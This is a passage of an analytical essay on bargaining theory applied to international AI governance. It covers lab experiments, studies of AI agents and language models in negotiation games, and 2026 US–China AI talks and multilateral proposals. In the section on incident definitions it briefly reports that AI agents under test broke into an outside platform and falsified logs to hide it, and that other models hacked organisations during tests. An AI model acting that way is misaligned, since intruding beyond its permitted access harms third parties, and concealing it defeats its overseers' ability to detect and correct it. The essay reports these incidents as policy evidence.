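Both splits are on the Pareto frontier, since neither player can get more tickets unless the other gets fewer. Across eight treatments, the experimenters varied which players knew both prizes and whether each player knew what the other had been told. The split of 20 and 80 became a focal point only when the $5 player knew both prizes, whether or not the $20 player did.

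The talks failed most often, in 33 per cent of cases, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and the $5 player was unaware of this. The $20 player then sincerely doubted that the other prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell whether this was a bargaining ploy. When players were unsure what the other knew, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but reached fewer agreements, so the knowledge gained them nothing on average. The $20 players were hurt by both the worse terms and the missed agreements.

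Governments could make similar rival claims about AI. A leader might offer a follower equal time on a shared computing cluster, and the follower might reply that the leader's companies would earn far more from each hour. The experiment suggests that the leader has a reason to keep those earnings private. But talks failed significantly less often when both players knew the prizes and each knew that the other knew them too. A published estimate of what each side would gain might therefore prevent some breakdowns, although it would also strengthen the follower's claim to a larger share.

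Such an estimate would help only if both sides accepted the measure. In another experiment that Roth describes, players learned the value of each other's prizes in an artificial commodity instead of money, and this information did not affect agreements in the same way. He took this as evidence that a bargaining position has to seem credible to both players. Governments would find it harder to agree on a measure for AI than students dividing a cash prize, for whom money is the obvious one, because the gains from AI include security and influence as well as income.

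These experiments are good evidence that people hold out for different principles even when every possible deal is efficient. The sums were small and the players had no legislature or industry to answer to, so the 33 per cent figure should not be read as a forecast for governments. The players could also divide the tickets almost any way they liked, which should have made compromise easier than if they had to choose among a few institutions.

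### Bargaining when power is about to shift

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested the commitment problem that Powell described, in which one side is about to become stronger and cannot promise not to use its new strength. In each round, player A offers player B a share of a resource worth 1 point, or $1. If B accepts, they divide it and may go on to another round. If B refuses, each pays 0.2 points, and a lottery gives one of them the whole resource for as long as the game lasts. B has a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round, but only 30 per cent from the second round on.

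Thirty-six students played a game with a 30 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and another thirty-six played a version with a 70 per cent chance. The first group earned $17 on average and the second $24, each for about an hour.

In the longer game, B should refuse any first offer. Refusing gives B a 70 per cent chance of owning the resource throughout. The game lasts 3.33 rounds on average, so that chance is worth 2.33 points, or 2.13 after subtracting the points B loses by refusing. If B accepts, A can offer at most 1 point in the first round and then needs to offer only 0.24 per round to stop B from refusing. Those later offers total 0.56 on average, so accepting is worth at most 1.56. In the shorter game, B has less to fear from later rounds and should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

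The table shows how often B refused the first offer in the second half of the experiment, when the students had some practice.

| First offer to B | Refused in the shorter game | Refused in the longer game |
|---|---|---|
| Any offer | 51% | 63% |
| 0.5 or more | 45% | 61% |
| 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers is only suggestive (*p* = 0.08, one-sided), but it is much clearer for generous offers (*p* < 0.01). In the first half of the experiment, the overall refusal rates were almost the same, at 55 and 54 per cent, which suggests that the students had to learn why the future mattered. Even with practice, they refused many offers in the shorter game and accepted more than a third in the longer one, so the model explains only part of what they did.

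The results support the claim that a longer shadow of the future can make breakdown more likely when power is shifting. They do not test Fearon's claim about hard bargaining, because in Tingley's longer game there is no deal that B should accept.

A state that leads in AI but expects its rival to overtake it would be in B's position. But a treaty could give it something the students did not have, such as a permanent veto or a fixed share of votes. Tingley suggests testing whether bargaining over the distribution of power itself would solve the problem. He also sees no clear reason why experienced leaders would respond differently from students to a longer future, though his experiment cannot confirm this.

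### How policy elites react to the risk of breaking an agreement

Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, surveyed 95 people much closer to real treaty decisions. The respondents averaged 22 years' experience in American government, business or interest groups, and included former members of Congress and senior trade officials. All of them read a description of a trade agreement. A randomly chosen group read that an independent mechanism would promptly take benefits away from any country that broke the rules, while the others read that there was no formal punishment.

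The respondents said how likely they would be to sign. The researchers then told them their own country had a 50 per cent chance of being unable to comply, and asked again.

| Stated chance of signing | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5% | 13% |
| 21–40% | 3% | 23% |
| 41–60% | 27% | 26% |
| 61–80% | 47% | 28% |
| 81–100% | 17% | 9% |

The stated chance of signing fell by about 15 percentage points on average. It fell by about 3 points more when the agreement had an enforcement mechanism, a difference that could be due to chance. Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that policymakers dislike making promises they may not keep, and not because they fear formal punishment.

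The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the sample was small. Given the margin of error around the 3 points, enforcement could have added as much as 12 points to the drop. The researchers also reminded all participants that failing to comply could damage their country's credibility, which may have limited any further effect of formal punishment.

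The warning lowered the stated chance of signing by about 11 points more among the most patient respondents than among the least patient. The researchers measured patience by offering choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. The difference fits the idea that patient respondents were worried about their country's reputation or about later retaliation. However, the researchers could not assign patience at random, so something else about patient people might explain it.

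A government that signs an AI agreement will often depend on private developers to keep it. The survey suggests that officials may hesitate to join even a voluntary agreement if they doubt they can control those companies. In that case, giving governments better legal powers over developers first might achieve more than choosing weaker enforcement to attract members.

The survey measured willingness to join a single agreement, so it does not show what respondents would give up to get the form they preferred. To study this, researchers could ask officials to choose between two AI agreements that differ in who leads, how members vote and whether the terms are binding. But respondents could insist on their preferred form without risking anything, whereas a government that holds out may end up with no agreement.

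### Agents with different rules for dividing gains

Companies and governments may eventually have AI systems negotiate for them. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens if developers separately train such systems to follow different principles of fairness. One of the games was an unequal version of the Battle of the Sexes. If both agents choose the first option, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

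Each outcome satisfies a reasonable principle. The first gives the highest total, 5 instead of 4, and the second gives the worse-off agent the most. Nash's rule favours a shared coin toss between them, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either outcome alone.

The agents were programs trained by reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour through trial and error to increase a reward, rather than language models. In versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there was one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents that followed the same principle of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different principles did much worse.

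Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch to another principle when they noticed the other side following it. In the unequal Battle of the Sexes, the agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable principle in common. But an agent willing to accept either principle always ended up with the one its inflexible opponent insisted on. Schelling's point about commitment therefore applies to software too, and a developer that expects its agent to meet flexible ones has a reason to make it inflexible.

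*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in a variant of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, earn points for territory they don't use to support armies, so all of them can do well by disarming. Most of the models disarmed and scored well as a group, but they were easy to exploit. These results are mainly evidence about cheating, though the paper also proved that a simplified version of the game contains a bargaining problem, in which two players each want the same neutral province. It did not test whether language models could solve that problem.

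### Language models in games of division and cheating

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of problem. In it, 15 language models played 1,535 short scenarios based on an MIT database of AI risks. In one, two defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played against a copy of itself, without communicating, and succeeded if the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

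| Game | Main difficulty | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by cheating | 47% | 2–98% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Each side prefers a different deal | 47% | 23–68% |
| Pure coordination | The sides must match but do not mind how | 80% | 50–92% |

The first two averages are the same, but the ranges are very different. The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends mostly on which model is playing, since Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated almost every time and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never. In the Battle of the Sexes, even the best model, again Claude 4.5 Opus, failed in about a third of cases, and the average success rate was slightly below the 50 per cent that two players would achieve by each tossing a coin. Two players who are willing to cooperate can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Battle of the Sexes they still have to guess which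 deal the other will choose.

The models matched 80 per cent of the time in pure coordination, which suggests that conflicting preferences make the Battle of the Sexes hard. Part of the gap between the two games may come from the order in which the researchers listed the options, because models in pure coordination tended to choose whichever came first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, in a version that also stated the payoffs, success fell by 10.5 points on average.

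Playing against a copy also makes coordination easier than it would be between rivals. Across all the games, pairs of different models did 6 points worse on average than pairs of the same model. The scores of individual models also go out of date quickly, and providers have already withdrawn Grok 4.1 Fast and one other model in the study.

Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the results with six of the models. The most effective was telling each model that a trusted mediator had recommended a particular action, which raised success across all the games from 62 per cent to about 93. The researchers chose the recommendations using Nash's rule, but both deals score equally under that rule in an ordinary Battle of the Sexes. Someone therefore had to decide which side the mediator would favour, which is the hardest part of problems of division. The result shows that models will usually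 follow a recommendation, but governments would first have to agree on a mediator, and one side would then have to accept a recommendation that favoured the other.

Promises sometimes made outcomes worse. In Chicken, two players head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. When the researchers told each model that the other had said it would swerve, crashes rose from 6 to 26 per cent, and to 38 per cent when they described the promise as a binding contract. The contract existed only in the instructions, and a real one would have prevented these crashes. The result shows that a model may respond to the other side's concession by demanding more.

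Communication worked better in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), where the models wrote their own messages. Four small open models played ten-round games in 19,200 pairings. In half of these, each player could send one non-binding sentence before each round. Players changed their action between rounds 18.9 per cent of the time with messages, compared with 63.8 per cent without. Players in the games with messages also cooperated more often and earned more.

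Much of that average comes from two of the models, which switched back and forth in more than 90 per cent of rounds when they could not communicate. They did this even in a game where one action was always better, so the switching looks more like a quirk of small models than a bargaining strategy. In the other two models, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

The study also mostly concerns steadiness and cooperation rather than how players divide gains. Its four games did not include the Battle of the Sexes. The closest was Snowdrift, which has the same structure as Chicken. Each player does best if the other gives way, but mutual cooperation gives both the same payoff and is an obvious compromise. Messages reduced switching in Snowdrift by 51.6 points. This suggests that talking can help models settle on an obvious compromise, but it does not show that they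 could choose between two deals that each favour a different side.

In all these games, the researchers decided what each outcome was worth. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to match each AI risk to the games that could describe it, and risks involving several parties fitted three games on average. They then wrote a separate scenario for each game, with matching payoffs. No one does this for governments, so one government may think the problem with a limit on AI training is that its rival will break it, while the rival thinks the problem is agreeing on whose threshold to use. They would then disagree about which problem to solve, as well as about the terms.

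## Observed negotiations between states over AI, 2023 to 2026

In real talks on AI, too, it has been hard to tell what kept governments from a serious agreement. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the EU called for an international institution to oversee the most capable models, while the United States and China agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents. All these governments may have wanted an agreement but disagreed about its form. Or the two leading states may have seen too little gain in a serious agreement, or no way to verify one, and so had nothing to bargain over.

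### The forms on offer

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three summits. The summits' declarations are not binding, and the agenda has changed with the host. Britain concentrated on extreme risks from the most advanced models. France broadened the subject in February 2025, and the United States and Britain declined to sign that summit's final statement. India, which hosted in February 2026, has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap in capability between countries, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain's plan for permanent safety summits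 failed because, as more governments came to care about AI, they stopped accepting Britain's focus on safety.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every member state. Neither can impose rules, but the United States still voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. A government that objected only to how an agreement divided the gains would have little reason to oppose the panel, which divides no gains, unless it expected the panel's findings to shape later rules. That expectation would seem reasonable under Morrow's model. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), the panel's first thematic brief dealt with AI safety and the risk of losing human control.

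China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Some observers saw WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, Britain and Australia. India belongs to Pax Silica and has not joined WAICO.

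The table compares these forms with the US–China channel and with the institution that the 20 countries and the EU want. The last two columns are judgements based on each form's membership and agenda.

| Form | Members | Subject | Most influential | Likely winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | Governments the host invites | Changes with the host | The host | Hosts with an agenda to promote |
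| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Evidence on benefits and risks | The experts | States with little expertise of their own |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | AI governance in general | The majority, which has no leading developer | Latecomers |
| WAICO | 29 founding states | Cooperation and governance | China | China, and members that use its models |
| US–China channel | Two states | Risks, benefits and incidents | Each can block the other | The two leaders |
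| Institution proposed in September 2026 | Open question | Standards, verification and capability thresholds | Open question | States without leading developers |

No state has accepted a binding limit on AI development through any of these forms, so voting rules have mattered less than the choice of participants and agenda. They would matter a great deal in an institution that could set standards, because one vote per state would give control to countries with no frontier developer.

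### From Beijing to Washington

The US–China talks of 2026 began with a summit in Beijing in mid-May. Chinese officials said afterwards that the two countries had agreed to pursue a dialogue on AI. A news agency's summary of the American fact sheet (Hindustan Times, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*) covered new boards on trade and investment, aircraft orders, farm purchases and Iran, but not AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they used "strategic stability" in different senses. Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the relationship.

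The United States and China also wanted different things. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing hoped to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. But according to Japan Today's *Trump says Xi is 'all business' as talks resume after Taiwan warning*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip export controls had not been a major topic. According to the Associated Press, the AI dialogue had made little progress by mid-September.

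Neither government sounded ready for an agreement that month. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules applied equally to its own companies. President Trump called the broader alarm about AI a "hoax" and, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit, wrote that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is".

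At talks with China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent described this as a communication channel, nothing like a treaty. Nikkei had reported that the US also intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal, and the account from Xinhua, the state news agency, did not mention it.

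They accepted within a week. After the Washington summit of 23–25 September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The two governments' quick agreement on a notification channel shows that they could agree on something about AI when both gained and neither gave up much. It does not show that they could agree on limits, because a notification channel does not restrict what either state may build or require them to choose between rival voting rules or inspectors.

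Even so, the two governments described their agreement differently. The table compares the American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese State Council's text in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The last row covers the later summit in Shenzhen, using Bessent's account for the American side and Xinhua's for the Chinese side.

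| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Next meeting of the dialogue | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Human control | No autonomous AI in major military actions | AI should remain under human control |

The governments can each use their own term without affecting the other, so the difference over names is harmless. Their difference over human control could matter more, because it is hard to hold a government to a commitment it does not acknowledge.

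### What counts as an incident

Neither government has explained when it would have to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The Tribune contrasted this with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

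VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked specialists which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

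These definitions would burden the two states differently. Several of the best-known accidents of 2026 involved American developers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI software platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. If the channel covered only accidents in testing, Washington might have more to report than Beijing, at least until Chinese developers disclosed similar cases.

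If it also covered deliberate attacks, the United States could use it to complain about Chinese models, which Bessent blames for AI-based cyberattacks. China's security minister has warned that people could use models from Anthropic and OpenAI against Chinese infrastructure. Each government therefore has a reason to want a definition that covers incidents involving the other's models, which creates a small distributive dispute within an agreement that both sides wanted.

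Enforcement is easier for some incidents than others. If an agent breaks into computers in the other country, the victim may find out, so a government that stays silent risks embarrassment. An accident that never leaves the laboratory is much easier to hide, and a full report on it could reveal what the model can do. Triolo said how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. He also thought each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a government could break its promise because nobody had told it about an accident.

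On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could eventually make limits easier to verify, because each side would understand the other's tests. Nine days later, it was still unclear what the incident channel would cover or how it would work. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two governments had agreed in principle only to explore it, which is weaker than the White House's wording in September.

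### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Rediff (2026) printed Bessent's account next to Xinhua's more general one, in which Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report.

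In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend this to all major military operations, but the evidence that China accepted the extension is thin. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that on the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders were therefore able to put a shared principle in writing, but the public evidence for the AI understanding consists mainly of Bessent's interview.

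TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. A commander might approve a whole operation and let AI choose the targets, or might have to confirm every strike. A strict rule would be a greater disadvantage to whichever state gained more from automated weapons. The United States was planning to expand in this area. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, its Secretary of War had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

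Verification would also be difficult. An outside observer can see a drone strike but usually cannot tell whether a person approved it. If neither side can check, both can accept the principle without giving up much and interpret it as they like. Fearon expected states in this position to make vague agreements for political purposes. The Shenzhen understanding fits that description, although it could also be the first step towards a more exact rule.

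### Chip controls as leverage

Access to advanced chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in exchange for limits on AI. Washington restricts these exports because it thinks the chips would strengthen China's military and AI developers. Greer kept the controls out of the New York talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The next day Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, but its account of the summit did not mention chips.

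Because chips were kept out of the talks, the incident channel did not have to wait for a settlement of the wider dispute over technology. But excluding chips also removes a concession that one state could offer the other in exchange for agreement, which matters more if the two states ever discuss burdensome limits.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a limit on training would benefit the United States by 6 and harm China by 2, because it would preserve the American lead. Looser chip controls would benefit China by 5. If they harmed the United States by 4, the two measures together would leave the United States 2 better off and China 3 better off. If they harmed the United States by 10, the two states would be 1 worse off in total, and no side payment could make both of them gain.

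In either case, the United States might begin by refusing to discuss chips. If it would lose 4 from looser controls, it could be holding out for a better offer, but if it would lose 10, there is no deal it would accept. The refusal alone does not show which is true, but an offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits would be good evidence of the smaller loss.

So far, the American government has moved in the opposite direction. Tighter controls could still strengthen its bargaining position by making China worse off without an agreement, as in Nash's model. But China would have to believe that concessions on AI could bring relief from them, and American officials have not publicly signaled that they could. Bessent presented the American lead as a goal in itself. The timing of this move may have had more to do with domestic politics, since a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had drawn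 attention to sales to China.

The value of chips as a side payment is also uncertain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy under licence, and that they had ordered few. Bessent thought orders were low because China was building its own chip industry, which he believed was many years behind. If he is right, permission to buy more H200s would be a weak inducement. The United States would have to offer better chips, which would reduce its lead further.

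China also has leverage because it supplies rare earths that American industry needs. It suspended its export controls on them as part of a wider trade truce, which the two governments have extended to 10 January 2027. The same senior economic officials handle tariffs, rare earths and AI incidents, so they are well placed to link these issues. The two governments have announced agreements on all three at the same summits, but no public evidence shows that either side conceded on one to gain on another.

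### The call for a multilateral institution

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations on 21 September, one day after the talks in New York. The initial endorsers were 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The list remained open to further endorsements.

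In the Call, the leaders asked developers to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and they asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request was for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The Call did not ask for a slowdown in AI development.

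It also left open most of the terms that would divide its supporters. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. An institution would need rules on votes, inspectors and thresholds before it could act, and countries such as Germany and Kenya might want very different things from it. The leaders' agreement is therefore better evidence that they see a gain from oversight than that they could agree on how to run it.

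The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not initially endorse the Call. Leicht had predicted that countries would avoid international projects that might lose them American goodwill, because they need American chips and models. The absence of Britain, Japan and India, which all belong to Pax Silica, fits this prediction. But Australia also belongs to Pax Silica and endorsed the Call, so dependence on the United States cannot be the whole explanation.

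China's absence is harder to interpret. Its government presents itself as a supporter of global AI governance, and Xi has spoken of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China might object to outside verification, or it might support a similar institution if it wrote the draft. Its decision to found WAICO is consistent with both possibilities.

Trump objected more explicitly. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow measures to control and stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements suggest that he objects to one form of agreement, in which many countries set rules for American companies, rather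 than to all agreements.

In this apparent dispute over form, the endorsers want an institution that includes the United States, but so far they have offered it little in return. The United States can talk to China directly and ignore the rest of the world's proposals. Its position is closer to that of the states with observation satellites in the 1980s, which had no reason to bargain, than to that of a side in Fearon's war of attrition, where both sides lose while they wait. The endorsers could change this if they controlled something the United States needed, such as a large market or chipmaking equipment, and agreed among themselves to use it as leverage.

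The Tribune's article recommends that India use the rivalry between the two powers in a similar way, by helping to define incidents and capability thresholds before Washington and Beijing settle the terms for everyone. If the two powers define these terms early, they could gain the same advantage that Mattli and Büthe found for companies that arrive with a finished draft. The two powers have not published a definition so far.

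### Is there an agreement to bargain over?

In an essay written before the 2026 talks, Leicht argues that no design, however clever, could reconcile the main powers, because they have too little to gain from preventive agreements, meaning treaties or institutions that governments create before powerful AI arrives. If the United States wanted to change how companies develop AI, it could mostly do so through its own laws. It might want other countries' help on trade, military bases or export controls, but not on AI regulation. Verification would also require the leading powers to expose their models and training methods just as they were coming to see these as strategic secrets.

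He adds that governments disagree about how important AI is and are likely to change their minds during long negotiations. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation. Once AI became politically important, senior politicians reopened compromises that officials had reached, and the law almost failed. An international agreement would face the same danger with many more governments involved.

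The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Leicht expected international agreements to be narrow and to follow alarming events, with heads of government making the main decisions. The incident channel closely matches this description. It covers one problem, it was created after AI agents broke into outside systems, and the two presidents approved it at a summit. No government has accepted the broad, preventive treaty that he considered unrealistic.

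Leicht's account of what the United States wants has proved less accurate. He wrote that it did not want other countries to do more on anything related to AI, yet Bessent asked China for notifications and proposed the channel himself. Leicht also argued that most governments had not grasped AI's importance, but the September Call suggests that many leaders now have. Both developments fit his broader view that incentives have to change first. He points to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships.

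David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, raised a different objection before the Washington summit. He said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify whether it kept any commitment on AI. In his words, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He contrasted this with the Cold War, when the United States could check some Soviet promises.

This objection is strongest against limits on training, because a state could gain a lot from a secret programme. It is weaker against an exchange of incident reports, because a state gains much less by withholding a report. The Cold War comparison also supports Sacks's claim less than he suggests, because the superpowers had no agreed way to verify limits on missiles until they had reconnaissance satellites. His claim could be true of AI in 2026 and become false if verification methods improve, such as chips that report their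 own use. He would also need to explain why intrusive inspections could not work. Leicht's explanation that both powers would refuse to expose their secrets is more convincing than the claim that verification is impossible.

The content of the talks supports Leicht and Sacks on limits to AI development. The SALT negotiators argued over numbers of missiles, but neither the United States nor China has published a proposed threshold for AI, a formula for dividing computing power or a plan for inspections. Their agreements cover subjects that need little verification. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could produce. He said the United States has the lead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

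McGuire's point could equally support the first explanation, that both governments want an agreement but not on the terms available now. A leader that expects to extend its lead and a follower that expects to close the gap would each think they could get better terms by waiting, though they cannot both be right. As in the talks on the Baruch Plan, their combined expectations might exceed what any agreement could provide, even if both would be better off with one. Bessent's insistence that the United States must stay ahead also resembles Dulles's wish in 1955 not to settle too soon.

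Two other observations favour the first explanation. Both presidents have said in public that they want some rules for safety, which would be odd if their governments saw nothing to gain. The condition from the account linked to Chinese state media was that the United States regulate its own companies before substantive talks began. A state that had ruled out an agreement could use such a condition as an excuse, but a state that feared having to make the first concession would also demand it.

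The evidence differs by subject. The two powers both stood to gain from an agreement on incidents and have begun to divide that gain. Governments openly prefer different forms for a multilateral institution, but the two strongest have little reason to compromise. The lack of detailed proposals for limiting frontier development suggests that the main obstacle is more likely to be a small expected gain or poor verification than a dispute over terms.

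### What public statements leave out

In 2026, public statements were a poor guide to what governments would accept. Beijing was silent after the New York talks, which could have looked like a refusal, but it agreed to the channel days later. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI where it was, then approved a new dialogue about its risks. Both governments may have been bargaining, speaking to voters or officials at home, or still making up their minds.

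A public refusal can also be a commitment of the kind Schelling described. By rejecting "globalist" regulation in a speech, Trump made it more embarrassing for himself to accept a UN institution later. This could help him get better terms if he might have accepted one on good terms, but it changed nothing if he would have refused anyway. The wording of the speech does not show which was the case.

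Officials in the same government may privately disagree. Bessent spoke of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, but played them down after the Shenzhen summit. Commerce or the military might reject a concession the Treasury would accept. Outsiders know even less about such disagreements in Beijing. Historians learned Dulles's reasoning from an internal memo, and similar evidence on the AI talks may take decades to appear.

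What governments do next will be more informative. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that on 3 December American developers renewed commitments to the White House to adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to hire outside auditors. The commitments are voluntary, so they may not satisfy China's condition that American rules bind American companies. If the United States made them compulsory and China then opened detailed talks, the dispute over the order of steps would look genuine, but if China responded with a new condition, it would look more like an excuse.

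The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's wider agenda and was treating the event largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. A published definition of an AI incident would show that the two governments can agree on a term that burdens them unequally. An offer to trade chip access for verified limits would be much stronger evidence that they think a larger agreement is worth bargaining over.

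## Observed bargaining by AI developers

AI developers have no vote in talks between states, unlike Comsat, which held the American votes in Intelsat. Their influence comes from what they can offer a government or withhold from it.

### What developers and governments hold

Writers on AI governance often discuss what "we" should build. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, objects that the word hides who has power over AI and why they might use it. On his account, governments control markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs such as chips, while a few companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to keeping their digital laws consistent with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

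Information is probably the developers' greatest strength in bargaining. From August to October 2026, the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR unprecedented access to internal data but kept the right to redact non-public information. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help competitors. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but readers had to take them largely on trust. A government negotiating a limit on AI research would have the same difficulty unless the law gave it access.

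Skilled staff are scarce, which helps the companies that employ them but also gives the staff power over those companies. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, though Reis cites signs that such resistance has since weakened (*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, 2025). In November 2026, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies could no longer safely release their strongest internal models, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Staff can also spread practices between companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those firms then take more interest in those practices (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier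 Essay*).

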